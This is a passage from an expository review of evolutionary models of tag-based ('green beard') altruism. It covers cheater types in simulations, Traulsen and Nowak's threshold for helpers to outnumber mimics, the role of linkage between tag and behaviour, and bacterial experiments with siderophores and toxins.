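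Spector and Klein describe the mechanism as a form of kin selection, but they also report significant altruism when the donor loses as much as the recipient gains. Hamilton's rule alone would not predict that, because helping on those terms can at best break even, and only if donor and recipient have a relatedness of 1. Their explanation therefore includes interactions between altruism, genetic drift (random changes in which traits are common) and fecundity. Altruism can evolve in this simulation under very unfavourable terms, but those terms may be more or less unfavourable in real populations, depending on how reproduction works there.

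### Four kinds of cheater

In Roberts and Sherratt's program, a small increase in tolerance is enough to turn a mimic into a helper. In 2013, Shutters and Hales tested what happens when mimics convert less easily, using a program now public as *The emergence of tag-mediated altruism in structured societies* (2023). They called mimics "cheaters" and distinguished four kinds.

Ultraweak cheaters, the exploiters in the 2001 program, can refuse agents with nearby tags but must help exact matches. Weak cheaters, as in Roberts and Sherratt's version, can lower their tolerance to minus one millionth and refuse everyone. Medium cheaters have a separate trait that switches off all helping, though a later mutation can switch helping back on. In strong cheaters the switch is irreversible, so none of their descendants can ever help.

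The standard case had 100 agents on a ring, each able to meet the ten nearest on either side. It used three pairings per generation, a cost of 0.1 and a mutation rate of 0.01. Every simulation began without medium or strong cheaters, which could arise only by mutation. Shutters and Hales ran each combination of settings 100 times for 30,000 generations and averaged the donation rate over the last 1,000. Each of the other rows in the table changes one setting of the standard case, except the last, which uses the original parameters of 2001: a mutation rate of 0.1 and the whole population within reach.

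| Setting | Ultraweak | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 97.3% | 16.9% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Only the two nearest neighbours within reach | 91.8% | 86.6% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Whole population within reach | 97.7% | 8.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Mutation rate of 0.001 | 99.8% | 48.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 900 agents | 94.4% | 33.5% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Original parameters | 73.8% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

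The first column confirms that cooperation is secure if agents must help exact matches. When mutation is rarer, cooperation is even higher than in 2001, because fewer agents have stray tags. The second column reproduces both Roberts and Sherratt's collapse and Spector and Klein's recovery. The 3.8% in the last row is higher than the 1.48% that Roberts and Sherratt reported. The new program broke ties with a coin toss, which may account for the difference.

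Medium cheaters reduce cooperation on the ring far more than weak ones do. When each agent can reach only two neighbours and the mutation rate is 0.01, the donation rate is 86.6% with weak cheaters and 15.7% with medium ones. The highest rate Shutters and Hales found with medium cheaters in 2013 was 19.4%, with two neighbours and ten pairings. So the ring restores cooperation only if agents refuse to help because their tolerance is slightly too low, and it offers much less protection if mutation can switch helping off directly.

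Weak cheaters seem to have contributed little to the damage done by medium cheaters, although they could also be present in these simulations because tolerance could still fall below zero. When Shutters and Hales put the floor back at zero, the donation rate with medium cheaters increased by an average of only 1.3%, and with strong cheaters it remained at zero.

These results conflict with Riolo and colleagues' claim, in their reply, that cooperation also emerged when they added a trait for never donating, which medium cheaters have. Shutters and Hales found a donation rate of only 1.6% with the original parameters. They called the discrepancy puzzling because the reply included neither the donation rates nor the details of the experiment.

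A possible explanation is how often the trait changed. In the 2013 program, one mutation rate governed the tag, the tolerance and the switch. At the original rate of 0.1, a tenth of every helper's offspring became medium cheaters, about six times the share that would become weak cheaters if the helper had a tolerance of 0.010. Riolo and colleagues had listed the rate at which such agents appear as a factor that mattered, so they may have used a lower rate. Reducing the shared rate to 0.001 lowered the donation rate from 5.2% to 0.3%, but it also made new tags rarer along with new cheaters. Shutters and Hales suggest that populations with medium cheaters need frequent mutation because it creates the diversity from which new groups of helpers form.

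The exact rates also depend on how the program turns payoffs into offspring. In a 2015 study of medium cheaters on a ring of 400 agents, Shutters and Hales found that donation dropped sharply wherever the number of pairings reached a multiple of b/c. With ten pairings, agents donated in 24.0% of meetings when b/c was a few millionths above 10, but in only 12.6% when it was a millionth below. This is probably because reproduction depends on the ranking of scores. When b/c is just above 10, an agent loses slightly less by making all ten possible donations than it gains by receiving one, and when b/c is just below 10, it loses slightly more. Real populations are unlikely to be so sensitive to a few millionths, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

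### Cheaters that cannot change back

Strong cheaters reduced the donation rate to 0.0% at every setting, but much of this result follows from making the mutation irreversible. Helpers can turn into strong cheaters but not the other way around, so if the last helper in a population disappears, even by chance, nobody can ever donate again.

This would happen even if cheating gave no advantage. With a mutation rate of 0.01 and no selection, a population that starts with 100 helpers would on average have fewer than one left after about 460 generations. At the original rate of 0.1, it would take 44 generations, and at 0.001 about 4,600. Shutters and Hales began measuring the donation rate at generation 29,000. Helpers could have survived until then only if selection had favoured them enough to make up for the steady loss.

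The speed of the collapse is better evidence. Strong cheaters usually took over the whole population within 10 to 20 generations. At a mutation rate of 0.01, twenty generations of mutation alone would have left about 82 of the 100 agents as helpers, so most of the decline must have come from cheaters outscoring them. The last column shows zero because selection removed the helpers quickly and one-way mutation kept them from coming back.

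For the same reason, the simulations with strong cheaters do not test the main argument of the reply. Riolo and colleagues had claimed that new groups of helpers can replace those that mimics destroy, but in these simulations a population of mimics can never produce another helper. The medium cheaters are a fairer test, and the low donation rates with them are more serious evidence against the original model.

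Shutters and Hales included the irreversible case with social parasites in mind, such as birds that lay their eggs in the nests of other species and leave the hosts to raise the young. The offspring of such a parasite will not become helpful members of the host species. But these parasites come from outside, whereas strong cheaters in the simulation are the offspring of helpers. Each new cheater takes the place of an agent that might have helped, which harms the remaining helpers much more than the arrival of an outsider would. The program also keeps the population at a fixed size, so the cheaters continue to reproduce without falling in number after the last helper has gone. Real parasites that depend on their hosts would decline with them, and hosts from elsewhere might recolonise the area.

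### Agreement and disagreement

Both sides accept that the 2001 program forced agents to help exact matches, and that a group of helpers cannot protect itself for long once its members can withhold help. The collapse of cooperation under Roberts and Sherratt's conditions is equally well established, since Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, who built the original model, reproduced it. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (2011) treats the objection to these models as accepted. It also describes a model by Jansen and van Baalen in which agents may cooperate with or defect against others that share their tag, so mimics are possible from the start and any cooperation has to survive them.

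The original simulation therefore cannot show that tags protect helpers from mimics, because it contained no agent that could refuse to help its own kind. It is still good evidence for the more limited claim that groups with a common tag can form and replace one another in a well-mixed population if their members reliably help exact matches. Spector and Klein's ring shows that agents who mostly meet relatives can help this reliably without being forced to, although the medium cheaters show how easily that protection can fail.

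These experiments leave open whether a well-mixed population can sustain cooperation by replacing its groups quickly enough. The answer should depend on how often new tags appear relative to how often helpers stop helping, but Shutters and Hales changed both rates together.

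## Can helpers change tags faster than mimics follow?

In a well-mixed population, mimics eventually ruin every group of helpers, but helpers can still outnumber non-helpers on average if new groups form often enough to replace the ruined ones. Across several models, the required rate ranges from modest to almost impossible, depending on how agents acquire new tags and behaviour.

### The secret handshake

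*Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) showed how a new signal lets a few agents cooperate within an uncooperative population. It started from games with more than one evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. If one such strategy yields a lower payoff than another, a population can get stuck with the worse one.

Suppose two agents earn 1 each if both follow an old convention, 2 each if both follow a new one, and nothing if they follow different ones. A lone agent that switches to the new convention earns nothing. Robson's mutant avoids this by sending a signal, or "secret handshake", that doesn't reduce its earnings. It follows the new convention with agents that send the same signal and the old one with everybody else. It therefore earns 1 from the residents, as they do from one another, and 2 from its own kind, so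 it spreads.

Mimics are no threat in this game, because an agent that gave the handshake and then followed the old convention would earn nothing from those who recognised the signal. But in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that gives the handshake and then withholds its help receives b and saves c. Robson found that the handshake could produce only temporary cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. His argument suggests that cooperation will eventually evolve when the same players meet repeatedly.

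### Faster tags

Helpers whose handshake has become known can switch to another. In 2000 the computer scientist David Hales simulated a population in which this could happen repeatedly. As Szabó and Fáth describe the model, each agent had a fixed strategy, to cooperate or to defect, and one of a finite number of tags. It played the prisoner's dilemma with random partners that had the same tag. The tags were strings of bits, and an agent with no exact match played a random partner instead. Cooperation reached high levels only if the tags were long enough.

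Hales (2005), in *Change Your Tags Fast!*, proposed that tags must mutate faster than strategies, a condition that earlier tag models had met implicitly. This gives a group of helpers time to spread to new tags before one of its members becomes a free rider. Hales tested the idea by simulation and tentatively concluded that the condition is necessary for high levels of cooperation.

Long tags can change faster than behaviour even when every bit mutates at the same rate. If each bit has a 0.1% chance of mutating, a single bit for behaviour changes in 0.1% of births, but a 32-bit tag changes in about 3%. A helper is then about thirty times as likely to have an offspring with a new tag as to have one that stops helping.

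Rapid tag mutation also changes non-helpers' tags, but 32 bits allow over four billion tags, so a random change rarely produces one that a group is using. An outsider that deliberately copied a group's tag would not have to rely on chance. *The Emergence of Symbiotic Groups Resulting From Skill-Differentiation and Tags* allows for such invaders, but Hales's condition compares tag changes only with lapses inside the group.

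### How large must the benefit be?

*Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) worked out when helpers can stay ahead of mimics. Its model is a well-mixed population of N agents with K possible tags. Helpers help everyone with their own tag and nobody else, while non-helpers help nobody. At each step, a randomly chosen agent compares its payoff with another agent's and may copy both the other's tag and its behaviour. The higher the other's payoff is relative to its own, the more likely it is to copy. Occasionally an agent switches to a random combination of tag and behaviour.

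In one run with 50 agents, b = 1 and c = 0.5, every agent started as a red helper. Red mimics invaded after each agent had about 24 chances to copy another agent, and helping died out. Helping returned among blue agents after about 90 chances, and blue mimics invaded after about 120.

At first, helping returns by chance. A lone blue helper among red non-helpers has nobody to help and receives no help, so it scores the same as they do. If another agent happens to copy it, the two blues help each other and outscore everyone else. A red agent that started helping again would help other reds and get nothing in return.

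The outcome therefore depends on two rates. Let u be the rate at which agents change their behaviour but keep their tag, and v the rate at which they change both at once. Changes at rate u turn helpers into mimics of their own group, while changes at rate v turn non-helpers into founders of new groups. (Each kind of change can also happen in reverse, and the calculation includes this.)

If all these changes are rare, a newcomer either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arises. That leaves only two kinds of contest between helpers and non-helpers, one where they share a tag and one where their tags differ. The table gives the payoff to the first agent named in each column.

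| Contest | Helper meets helper | Helper meets non-helper | Non-helper meets helper | Non-helper meets non-helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tag | b − c | −c | b | 0 |
| Different tags | b − c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u × first row + v × second row | (u + v)(b − c) | −uc | ub | 0 |

Traulsen and Nowak justify their result by adding the two sets of payoffs, each weighted by how often that contest arises. Helpers are the more abundant on average if their two entries in the last row add up to more than the non-helpers' two entries:

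(u + v)(b − c) − uc > ub.

This simplifies to v(b − c) > 2uc, or

b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

The entries count equally because the gap between the two types' payoffs changes linearly as one replaces the other, so its average over a whole takeover equals its value when each type makes up half the population. At that point, a mimic's payoff is c higher than that of a helper with the same tag. The payoff of a helper with a new tag is (b − c)/2 higher than that of the old non-helpers. The 2 in this expression, and in the condition, is there because only half of the agents the helper meets are of its own kind.

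When b is 1 and c is 0.1, helpers are more abundant if v is more than two-ninths of u. They can be more abundant even if agents change behaviour alone four times as often as they change behaviour and tag together.

### Where new tags come from

Traulsen and Nowak applied the condition to one cultural model and two genetic ones. In the cultural model, an agent is equally likely to switch to any other combination of tag and behaviour. A red non-helper can become a helper with any of K − 1 new tags, but a red helper can become a red mimic in only one way. So v is K − 1 times u, and the condition becomes

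b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

The threshold is 3 for two tags, 1.5 for five and 1.2 for eleven. As the number of tags grows, it approaches 1, the lowest value at which helping produces any overall gain.

The threshold benefit is slightly higher in small populations. For two tags, the more exact formula in Traulsen (2008), *Mechanisms for similarity based cooperation*, gives a threshold of 3.08 with 100 agents and 4.33 with ten. With four agents or fewer, no benefit is large enough.

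Traulsen and Nowak defend the equal rates with the example of someone who realises that cooperation among reds has collapsed and thinks of starting again with blue. That seems possible, but it is easier to stop helping than to start a new group of helpers. Traulsen's later version allows for this difference. If there are eleven tags and a lapse is ten times as likely as a switch to helping with any one new tag, u and v are equal and the threshold rises from 1.2 back to 3.

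The first genetic model has separate genes. One bit determines behaviour, L other bits determine the tag, and each bit mutates with probability m. To found a new group, a non-helper's offspring needs a mutation in the behaviour bit and another in the tag, whereas a helper's offspring needs only one mutation to become a mimic. The rates are

u = m(1 − m)^L and v = m²L(1 − m)^(L−1),

where v leaves out the rare cases in which two tag bits mutate together. The ratio u/v is therefore (1 − m)/(mL). With ten tag bits and a mutation rate of 0.01, this is 0.99/0.1, or 9.9, so b/c must exceed 20.8. Lower mutation rates make matters worse, because double mutations become rarer much faster than single ones.

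This helps explain the low donation rates in the earlier simulations with medium cheaters, where the tag and the switch for helping mutated independently at the same rate. When that rate was 0.1, u/v was 9 and the threshold was 19, above the b/c of 10 used in the simulations. When the rate was 0.01, the threshold was 199. The comparison is rough because the simulations had stronger selection and more frequent mutation than the formula assumes, but it fits the finding that medium cheaters did more damage when mutation was rarer.

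In the second genetic model, one gene affects both tag and behaviour. Behaviour depends on n bits, L of which also affect the tag. Any mutation in the shared bits changes both traits, so the threshold is (2n − L)/L, which does not depend on the mutation rate.

| How changes occur | u/v | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, 2 tags | 1 | 3 |
| Equal rates, 5 tags | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Equal rates, 11 tags | 0.1 | 1.2 |
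| 11 tags, lapses ten times as likely | 1 | 3 |
| Separate genes, 10 tag bits, mutation rate 0.01 | 9.9 | 20.8 |
| Separate genes, 10 tag bits, mutation rate 0.0001 | 1,000 | 2,001 |
| One gene, 5 of 10 behaviour bits shared with the tag | 1 | 3 |

Traulsen and Nowak conclude that in a genetic model of a well-mixed population, helping evolves only if one gene encodes both tag and behaviour. They note that Jansen and van Baalen, who gave tag and behaviour separate genes, relied on local structure to sustain helping.

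### Rare changes and weak selection

The condition compares averages over a very long time. A population that satisfies it still spends long periods with no helping, and helpers may have only a slim majority on average. With 20 agents, five tags, b at 1 and c at 0.2, b/c is 5, well above the threshold of about 1.6. But when selection is very weak (an intensity of 0.01, on a scale where 0 makes copying entirely random), the average share of helpers is only 51.2% by Traulsen's formula.

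As selection grew stronger in the same example, helpers' share rose to about 75% at an intensity of 0.5, fell to about 59% at 8, and levelled off at 67% as selection approached the limit where agents always copy the higher scorer. At that limit, a single mimic is certain to take over a group of helpers. A single helper with a new tag has the same payoff as the non-helpers around it, so it is as likely to disappear as to gain a partner. Once it has a partner, the two are certain to take over. With five tags, four kinds of such helper can arise for every kind of mimic, and half of these helpers succeed. The population therefore switches to helping at twice the rate at which it switches away, and consists of helpers two-thirds of the time.

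By the same reasoning, helpers with only two tags would dominate the population a third of the time, however large the benefit. But under weak selection, they would dominate it more than half of the time if b/c exceeded 3. The simple threshold is therefore unreliable when small differences in payoff decide who reproduces, as they did in the 2001 program.

Changes must also be rare enough for each takeover to finish before another begins. Traulsen puts the limit well below 1/N², which is 0.0001 for 100 agents. The threshold of 20.8 for separate genes is therefore optimistic, because it assumes a mutation rate of 0.01, far too high for the formula to be accurate in a population of that size. At a rate of 0.0001, the threshold is already about 2,000.

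When random changes are more common, non-helpers with every tag may always be present, leaving no unused tag for helpers to adopt. Traulsen and Nowak's simulations still produced helping at higher mutation rates, but only when helping brought a larger benefit. In their example with five tags, non-helpers outnumbered helpers under strong selection when one copying step in ten produced a random change.

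The assumption that changes are rare also rules out one of the two kinds of mimic. While blue helpers are spreading through a red population, no red non-helper has time to acquire the blue tag and exploit them. Blue mimics appear only later, when a blue helper stops helping. The calculation therefore requires helpers to escape former helpers who share their tag, but not outsiders who adopt a new tag because they notice it is doing well.

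Unconditional helpers pose less of a problem. When Traulsen added them as a third type, under weak selection with many tags, helpers who used tags were still the most common type whenever b exceeded c. Non-helpers averaged less than a third of the population if b/c exceeded 3.

### Tags that change by small steps

In *Evolution of cooperation by phenotypic similarity* (2009), Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that helpers could do well even if tag and behaviour changed independently. In their model, a tag is a whole number with no upper or lower limit. An offspring inherits its parent's number, except that it has a probability v of getting the next number up and the same probability of getting the next number down. It also has a probability u of adopting a random behaviour. Everyone meets everyone, and helpers help only those with exactly their own number.

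The population forms a cluster that drifts along the number line. With 100 agents and v at 0.25, the standard deviation of their tags is about 7. The cluster sometimes splits, but usually only one part survives. Because the agents always have many different tags, some helpers already have tags that a mimic lacks, so they don't have to wait for a double mutation to escape it. This is closer to Hales's simulations than to Traulsen and Nowak's calculation, in which a single tag fills the population most of the time.

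Two agents with the same number tend to have a more recent common ancestor than two random agents, so they are also more likely to behave alike. Antal and colleagues calculated how much more likely. Let z be the probability that two agents have the same tag, and g the probability that they have the same tag and the same behaviour. Let h be the probability that two agents have the same tag and that one of them behaves like a third agent chosen at random. Under weak selection in a large population, helpers are the more abundant if

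bg − cz > (b − c)h.

When behaviour changes rarely and tags change often, g is z(1 − 0.5Nu) and h is about z(1 − 0.933Nu). Substituting these values reduces the condition to 0.433b > 0.933c, so b/c must exceed 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.15. In Hamilton's rule, this corresponds to a relatedness of about 0.46 between agents with the same tag.

Helpers can be in the majority here and still donate rarely. With 100 agents and v at 0.25, only about 7% of pairs have the same number, so even if every agent were a helper, they would donate in only about 7% of meetings. With 10,000 agents, the figure would be 0.7%, although each agent would still have dozens of others to help because everyone meets everyone. The share of helpers is therefore not comparable with the donation rates of around 74% in the 2001 simulation.

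The threshold of 2.15 is also the best case. It rises if agents change their behaviour more often, to about 2.57 when u is 1/(2N) and tags change in every birth. It rises much further if tags change slowly. For 100 agents with very rare changes in behaviour, the formula gives 2.2 when v is 0.25, 2.9 when v is 0.005 and 9.6 when v is 0.0005.

When tags are positions on a number line, the threshold cannot fall below 2.15 because some matches are coincidences. For example, one lineage's tag may change from 5 to 6 and back while another's stays at 5. When Antal and colleagues instead gave every mutant a tag that nobody had ever had, two agents could match only if neither lineage had changed its tag since their common ancestor. The threshold then fell towards 1 as tag changes became more frequent.

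*The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* extends the model to helpers that sometimes help agents with nearby tags. The probability of helping falls exponentially with the distance between the tags. At one setting, a helper helps 61% of the time at a distance of one step and 37% at two. Any such leniency raises the threshold, so exact matching is the most favourable rule. Adding tag dimensions lowers the threshold, as in the original model, because agents whose tags vary in many independent ways seldom match by chance.

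Whether real tags change faster than behaviour is an empirical question. Antal and colleagues suggest that they might, because a trait such as appearance may depend on many genes and helping on only a few, or because people may find it easier to change how they look than how they behave. In *Sympathy and similarity*, a commentary published alongside their paper, Sigmund pointed out that the results depend heavily on the pattern of mutation, and that data on this pattern were lacking.

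### Paying for a choice of tags

Adopting a new tag doesn't lower an agent's payoff in these models, though a real change of tag might take time or money. Wu, Fu and Wang (2018) report in *Phenotype affinity mediated interactions can facilitate the evolution of cooperation* that in their earlier work, agents' ability to switch tags promoted both cooperation and tag diversity, even when switching lowered their payoffs. In their 2018 model, each trait an agent displays lowers its payoff, and two agents are more likely to interact the more displayed traits they share.

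When the cost per trait was very low, non-helpers displayed many traits, which gave them more chances to meet and exploit helpers, and they outnumbered helpers overall. At a cost of 0.10 per trait, the two were about equally common. At higher costs, helpers were more common, and the most successful ones displayed only a few traits. This reduced their contact with one another, but it reduced their contact with non-helpers even more. Wu and colleagues compare these few traits to secret handshakes because non-helpers had trouble finding the right ones.

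Variety was more useful when agents had traits available that they were not currently displaying. Wu, Wang and Fu (2017), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of phenotypic diversity and contingent cooperation*, let the number of traits that an agent could potentially display evolve, at a cost for each. Non-helpers with few options outcompeted other non-helpers, whereas helpers kept a larger range. Helpers made up more than half of the population overall, even at a cost of 0.3, when the most common single type was a non-helper. However, in a related model of group interactions, Wu, Wang and Lee (2018), in *Evolution of joint cooperation under phenotypic variations*, found that an intermediate amount of variety supported the most cooperation, because each further option added to the cost.

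In the 2018 model of displayed traits, an agent's new traits are random, so non-helpers find the helpers' combination only by chance. But the traits are visible, so a non-helper that could copy them would not need to rely on chance unless copying itself took a lot of resources.

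## Should tag and behaviour be inherited together?

The standard view, restated in *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*, is that tag and behaviour should be inherited together, because a green beard is safe from mimics only if one gene, or a set of very tightly linked genes, produces both. But in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics*, Jansen and van Baalen (2006) found that helping died out when agents always inherited the two together, and that it lasted, with many tags existing side by side, when they were loosely linked.

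### A game played within each tag

In Jansen and van Baalen's model, one gene determines an agent's tag and another determines whether it helps, so every tag can have both helpers and mimics. Agents play the prisoner's dilemma, and helpers cooperate only with partners that have their own tag. Two helpers with the same tag earn R each, and two mimics earn P each. When a helper meets a mimic with its tag, the mimic earns T and the helper earns S. Helpers and mimics get the same payoff when they meet an agent with a different tag, so those meetings don't affect which of them does better.

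Population structure enters the model as a single number, v. This is the probability that an agent meets its own type, with the same tag and the same behaviour, because relatives live close together. Otherwise it meets a random member of the population. (This v has nothing to do with the v in Traulsen and Nowak's condition, which is the rate at which agents change tag and behaviour at once.)

Linkage is tight if recombination rarely separates a tag from a behaviour, and loose if it often does.

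### How many tags do helpers need?

Suppose that n tags are equally common and that the same share p of agents helps within each. Helpers gain from meeting their own type, because they then earn R where mimics earn P. They lose when a random partner happens to have their tag, which happens in (1 − v)/n of meetings. The loss is T − R if that partner is a helper and P − S if it is a mimic. Helpers and mimics do equally well when

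v(R − P) = ((1 − v)/n) × [p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)].

Solving for p gives the share of helpers at equilibrium:

p = [nv(R − P)/(1 − v) − (P − S)] / [(T − R) − (P − S)].

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and v = 0.1, the fraction of helpers is n/4.5 − 1, where n is the number of tags, so helpers persist only if there are more than 4.5 tags. Five tags give about 11% helpers, six give about 33%, and with nine everyone helps.

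The tags work by making a match better evidence of kinship. Because of population structure, 10% of an agent's meetings are with relatives. With only one tag, everyone matches, so those relatives make up only 10% of the partners it might help. With five tags, chance matches fall to 18% of meetings, so those relatives make up 36% of the partners it might help.

The effect is easiest to see in the donation game. A helper loses c by helping a random partner with a matching tag, whether or not that partner helps, so no mixture of helpers and non-helpers is stable. Helpers spread if b/c exceeds 1 + (1 − v)/(nv) and die out if it is lower. This is Hamilton's rule, with relatedness equal to the share of relatives among matching partners.

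| Equally common tags | Relatives among matching partners | Helpers in the prisoner's dilemma above | b/c needed in the donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| 4 | 31% | 0% | 3.25 |
| 5 | 36% | 11% | 2.8 |
| 6 | 40% | 33% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 50% | 100% | 2 |

### Boom and bust

The formula gives the share of helpers at which the two behaviours do equally well, but a population may not stay at that share. Suppose there is no recombination and red gains a few extra helpers by chance. All reds benefit, but each extra helper is worth twice as much to a red mimic as to a red helper. The mimic earns 4 more from meeting a helper than from meeting a mimic, while the helper earns 2 more than P. Red spreads, and its mimics soon outgrow its helpers. Help among reds then becomes scarce, red declines, and a tag with fewer mimics replaces it.

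With these payoffs, each swing is larger than the one before. A tag can disappear when it is at its rarest, and helpers cannot persist once fewer than five tags are left. Tight linkage doesn't keep mimics out in this model, because a red mimic passes on its tag and behaviour together as faithfully as a red helper does.

Recombination makes the swings smaller. When red has more than its share of helpers, matings between reds and others move some helping genes to other tags and bring non-helping genes into red. This weakens red's boom and gives the other tags helpers before those tags become too rare. Wu and colleagues similarly summarise Jansen and van Baalen's result as showing that looser coupling dampens the oscillations, which preserves the variety of colours and so raises cooperation.

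In a structured population, the common tag varies from place to place and over time, because in each area, independently, mimics replace helpers and are then replaced by helpers with a different tag. According to Traulsen and Nowak, tags produced high levels of cooperation in Jansen and van Baalen's spatial model even where population structure alone would have produced none.

Linkage can also be too loose. If genes recombine very often, every tag soon has the same share of helpers, and a rare tag loses the advantage of having few mimics. Agents with a common tag find more matches and receive more help, so the common tag replaces the others.

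The range between too tight and too loose linkage can be narrow. This example uses the payoffs above and assumes that agents mate at random, that two agents with different tags each earn P, and that each point of payoff adds 10 percentage points to an agent's growth rate. With five tags, a small disturbance dies out only if the recombination rate is between about 0.4% and 2.2% per generation. With six, the range shrinks to 1.0–1.5%, and with seven, no recombination rate makes the population stable. A lasting mix of many tags must therefore also depend on something else, such as mutations that restore lost combinations, or local populations that boom and crash at different times.

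### Two meanings of "linked"

Traulsen and Nowak's conclusion that helpers need a single gene for both traits applies to well-mixed populations, so it only seems to contradict Jansen and van Baalen's. In Jansen and van Baalen's formula, v is zero in a well-mixed population, and helpers cannot persist however many tags there are. Even if v were 0.01, helpers would need 50 tags.

Jansen and van Baalen also varied how faithfully offspring inherit an existing combination of tag and behaviour, whereas Traulsen and Nowak varied what happens when a mutation creates a new combination. Traulsen and Nowak's agents always copy another agent's tag and behaviour together, so the linkage is complete by Jansen and van Baalen's standard, and the population does go through booms and busts. A single gene for both traits helps cooperation in Traulsen and Nowak's model because a mutant that stops helping may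 also lose its tag, and then can't exploit its former group.

If neighbouring genes code for the tag and the behaviour, they rarely recombine, so Jansen and van Baalen would call them tightly linked. But a mutation in one usually leaves the other unchanged, so Traulsen and Nowak would treat them as separate. Both models predict that helpers will struggle in this case. Helpers are much safer if a single molecule serves as both the tag and the help, because losing one then means losing the other. However, *Evolutionary game dynamics in phenotype space* (2008), which places tags on a number line, shows that neither a single gene nor population structure is necessary in every model.

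### Linkage in a divided population

*Constraints on the Origin and Maintenance of Genetic Kin Recognition* (Rousset and Roze, 2007) examines linkage with a more detailed account of population structure. It divides the population into many small groups and calculates how migration, group size and recombination affect the genes that group members share, instead of assuming a fixed chance of meeting one's own type. Each agent interacts with everyone in its group and, if it has the gene for helping, helps those with its tag. Because of the way agents compete for places within their group, population structure favours helping in this model only if there are at least two tags.

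Rousset and Roze found that selection alone rarely preserved both the tags and the helping. With groups of six, 10% migration and 5% recombination, a stable balance was possible only if the benefit of helping was neither too small nor too large. With 25% migration, they found no stable balance in groups of more than two, whatever the recombination rate.

Mutation helped maintain cooperation by repeatedly restoring rare tags and helpers. In one example, the population went through large cycles at a mutation rate of one in 100,000, went through smaller cycles at one in 10,000, and settled into a steady mixture at one in 1,000. Selection alone does not preserve the tags in this mixture, because the same population loses them if mutation stops.

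Their simulations support Jansen and van Baalen's claim that perfect linkage isn't always best. Helping was often most common at two recombination rates, zero and a somewhat higher one. Tag diversity was lowest when linkage was tightest, because a gene for helping stayed with one tag as it spread and carried that tag to high frequency. But helping usually became common only when migration and recombination were both low, typically below 10% each. When either rate was higher, helpers were mostly in the minority.

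The number of possible tags also mattered far less in Rousset and Roze's simulations than in the simple formula. Going from five tags to six triples the share of helpers in the formula, but allowing more than two tags made only a slight difference in the simulations. The formula assumes that all tags are equally common, whereas selection in the simulations kept making some of them rare. The 4.5-tag threshold is therefore better read as a lower limit under favourable conditions than as a prediction that five tags will be enough.

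Rousset and Roze also questioned whether Jansen and van Baalen had modelled green beards. Agents in the model help anyone who shares their tag, whichever tag it is, and when linkage is loose, a match is useful mainly because it suggests a common family. Gardner and West agree that this is kin recognition, the armpit effect described earlier. They reject Jansen and van Baalen's suggestion that green beards have much wider scope than biologists had assumed, and attribute the result to mutation, which replaces the tags that kin recognition tends to eliminate.

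The result stands, but this objection changes what it applies to. Loose linkage can help animals that use varied marks to recognise relatives, but it would not save a single green-beard gene in a population of strangers, where a shared mark does not indicate shared ancestry. The distinction becomes less clear when recombination is very rare, as Rousset and Roze acknowledge, because each tag may then belong to its own lineage of helpers.

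### Later models with many colours

*Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition* (Scott, Grafen and West, 2022) models agents that can keep looking for a partner with a matching tag, instead of losing their chance to help when the first partner's tag is different. The model has up to 100 tags, recombination between tag and behaviour, and no tag mutation. When agents could search their group freely, many tags and a substantial share of helpers persisted wherever kin selection favoured helping only those with a matching tag.

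A rare tag tends to become associated with helping, because its bearers mostly match with close relatives and mimics gain little from it. Recombination keeps breaking up this association, and in earlier models the remaining association was usually too weak to make up for the rare tag's lack of matches. If agents can keep searching, those with a rare tag find partners too, so even a weak association lets the tag spread. In one run, with 8% recombination and 30% migration, rare tags became associated with helping, spread, and then lost the association as they became common. Cooperation with loosely linked tags may therefore be more likely among animals that can choose their partners than among microbes that interact with whatever is next to them.

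Mimics can also preserve variety. *An evolutionary mechanism for diversity in siderophore-producing bacteria* (Lee, van Baalen and Jansen, 2011) models bacteria that release molecules called siderophores to collect iron. Each strain's tag is its receptor, which accepts only one type of siderophore. Mimics keep the receptor but produce no siderophores. They displace producers of their own type from a patch, and producers of another type then displace them.

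Mimics could persist indefinitely when there was one type of siderophore, but not when there were two or more. After the mimics disappeared, chance made some types of producer more common than others. If one type became common enough, its mimics could spread again, reduce its numbers and die out once more. At the colonisation and extinction rates in the main simulations, this threshold is about 55% of all patches. Three types all survived when mimics were present, but chance eventually eliminated two of them when mimics were absent. So although mimics are associated with collapse, here their brief local outbreaks also helped cooperation by preventing any one tag from taking over everywhere.

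An experiment confirmed the steps of this mechanism but not its outcome. *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Stilwell, Lowe and Buckling, 2018) tested two producing strains of the bacterium and a mimic of each. In broth, both mimics eliminated their own producer in all six trials, and the other producer eliminated the mimics in eleven of twelve. When both producers were present with only one mimic, the producer without its mimic won every time. But when both producers and both mimics were present, the mimics did not preserve diversity in broth, on agar or in compost. One strain dominated on agar and in compost with or without the mimics. Lee and colleagues had assumed that all producers competed equally well, and a difference between the real strains apparently overrode the mimics' effect.

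Some genes with many variants seem to work as green beards. Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues (2017), in *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba*, describe a gene whose variants predict which amoebae cooperate with each other. Bacteria that poison their competitors can also combine tight linkage with many tag variants. A producer carries closely linked genes for a toxin and for immunity to it, so it harms only bacteria without the immunity. Biernaskie, Gardner and West (2013), in *Multicoloured greenbeards*, found that several toxin types could coexist, especially when few lineages founded each patch and competition within it was strong.

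In that system, the mimic is a strain that keeps the immunity but makes no toxin. It outcompetes producers because making the toxin reduces fitness, but immunity does too, so susceptible bacteria outcompete the mimic. Producers can then return and poison the susceptible bacteria. Jansen and van Baalen's mimics have no such weakness, because carrying their tag doesn't reduce fitness.

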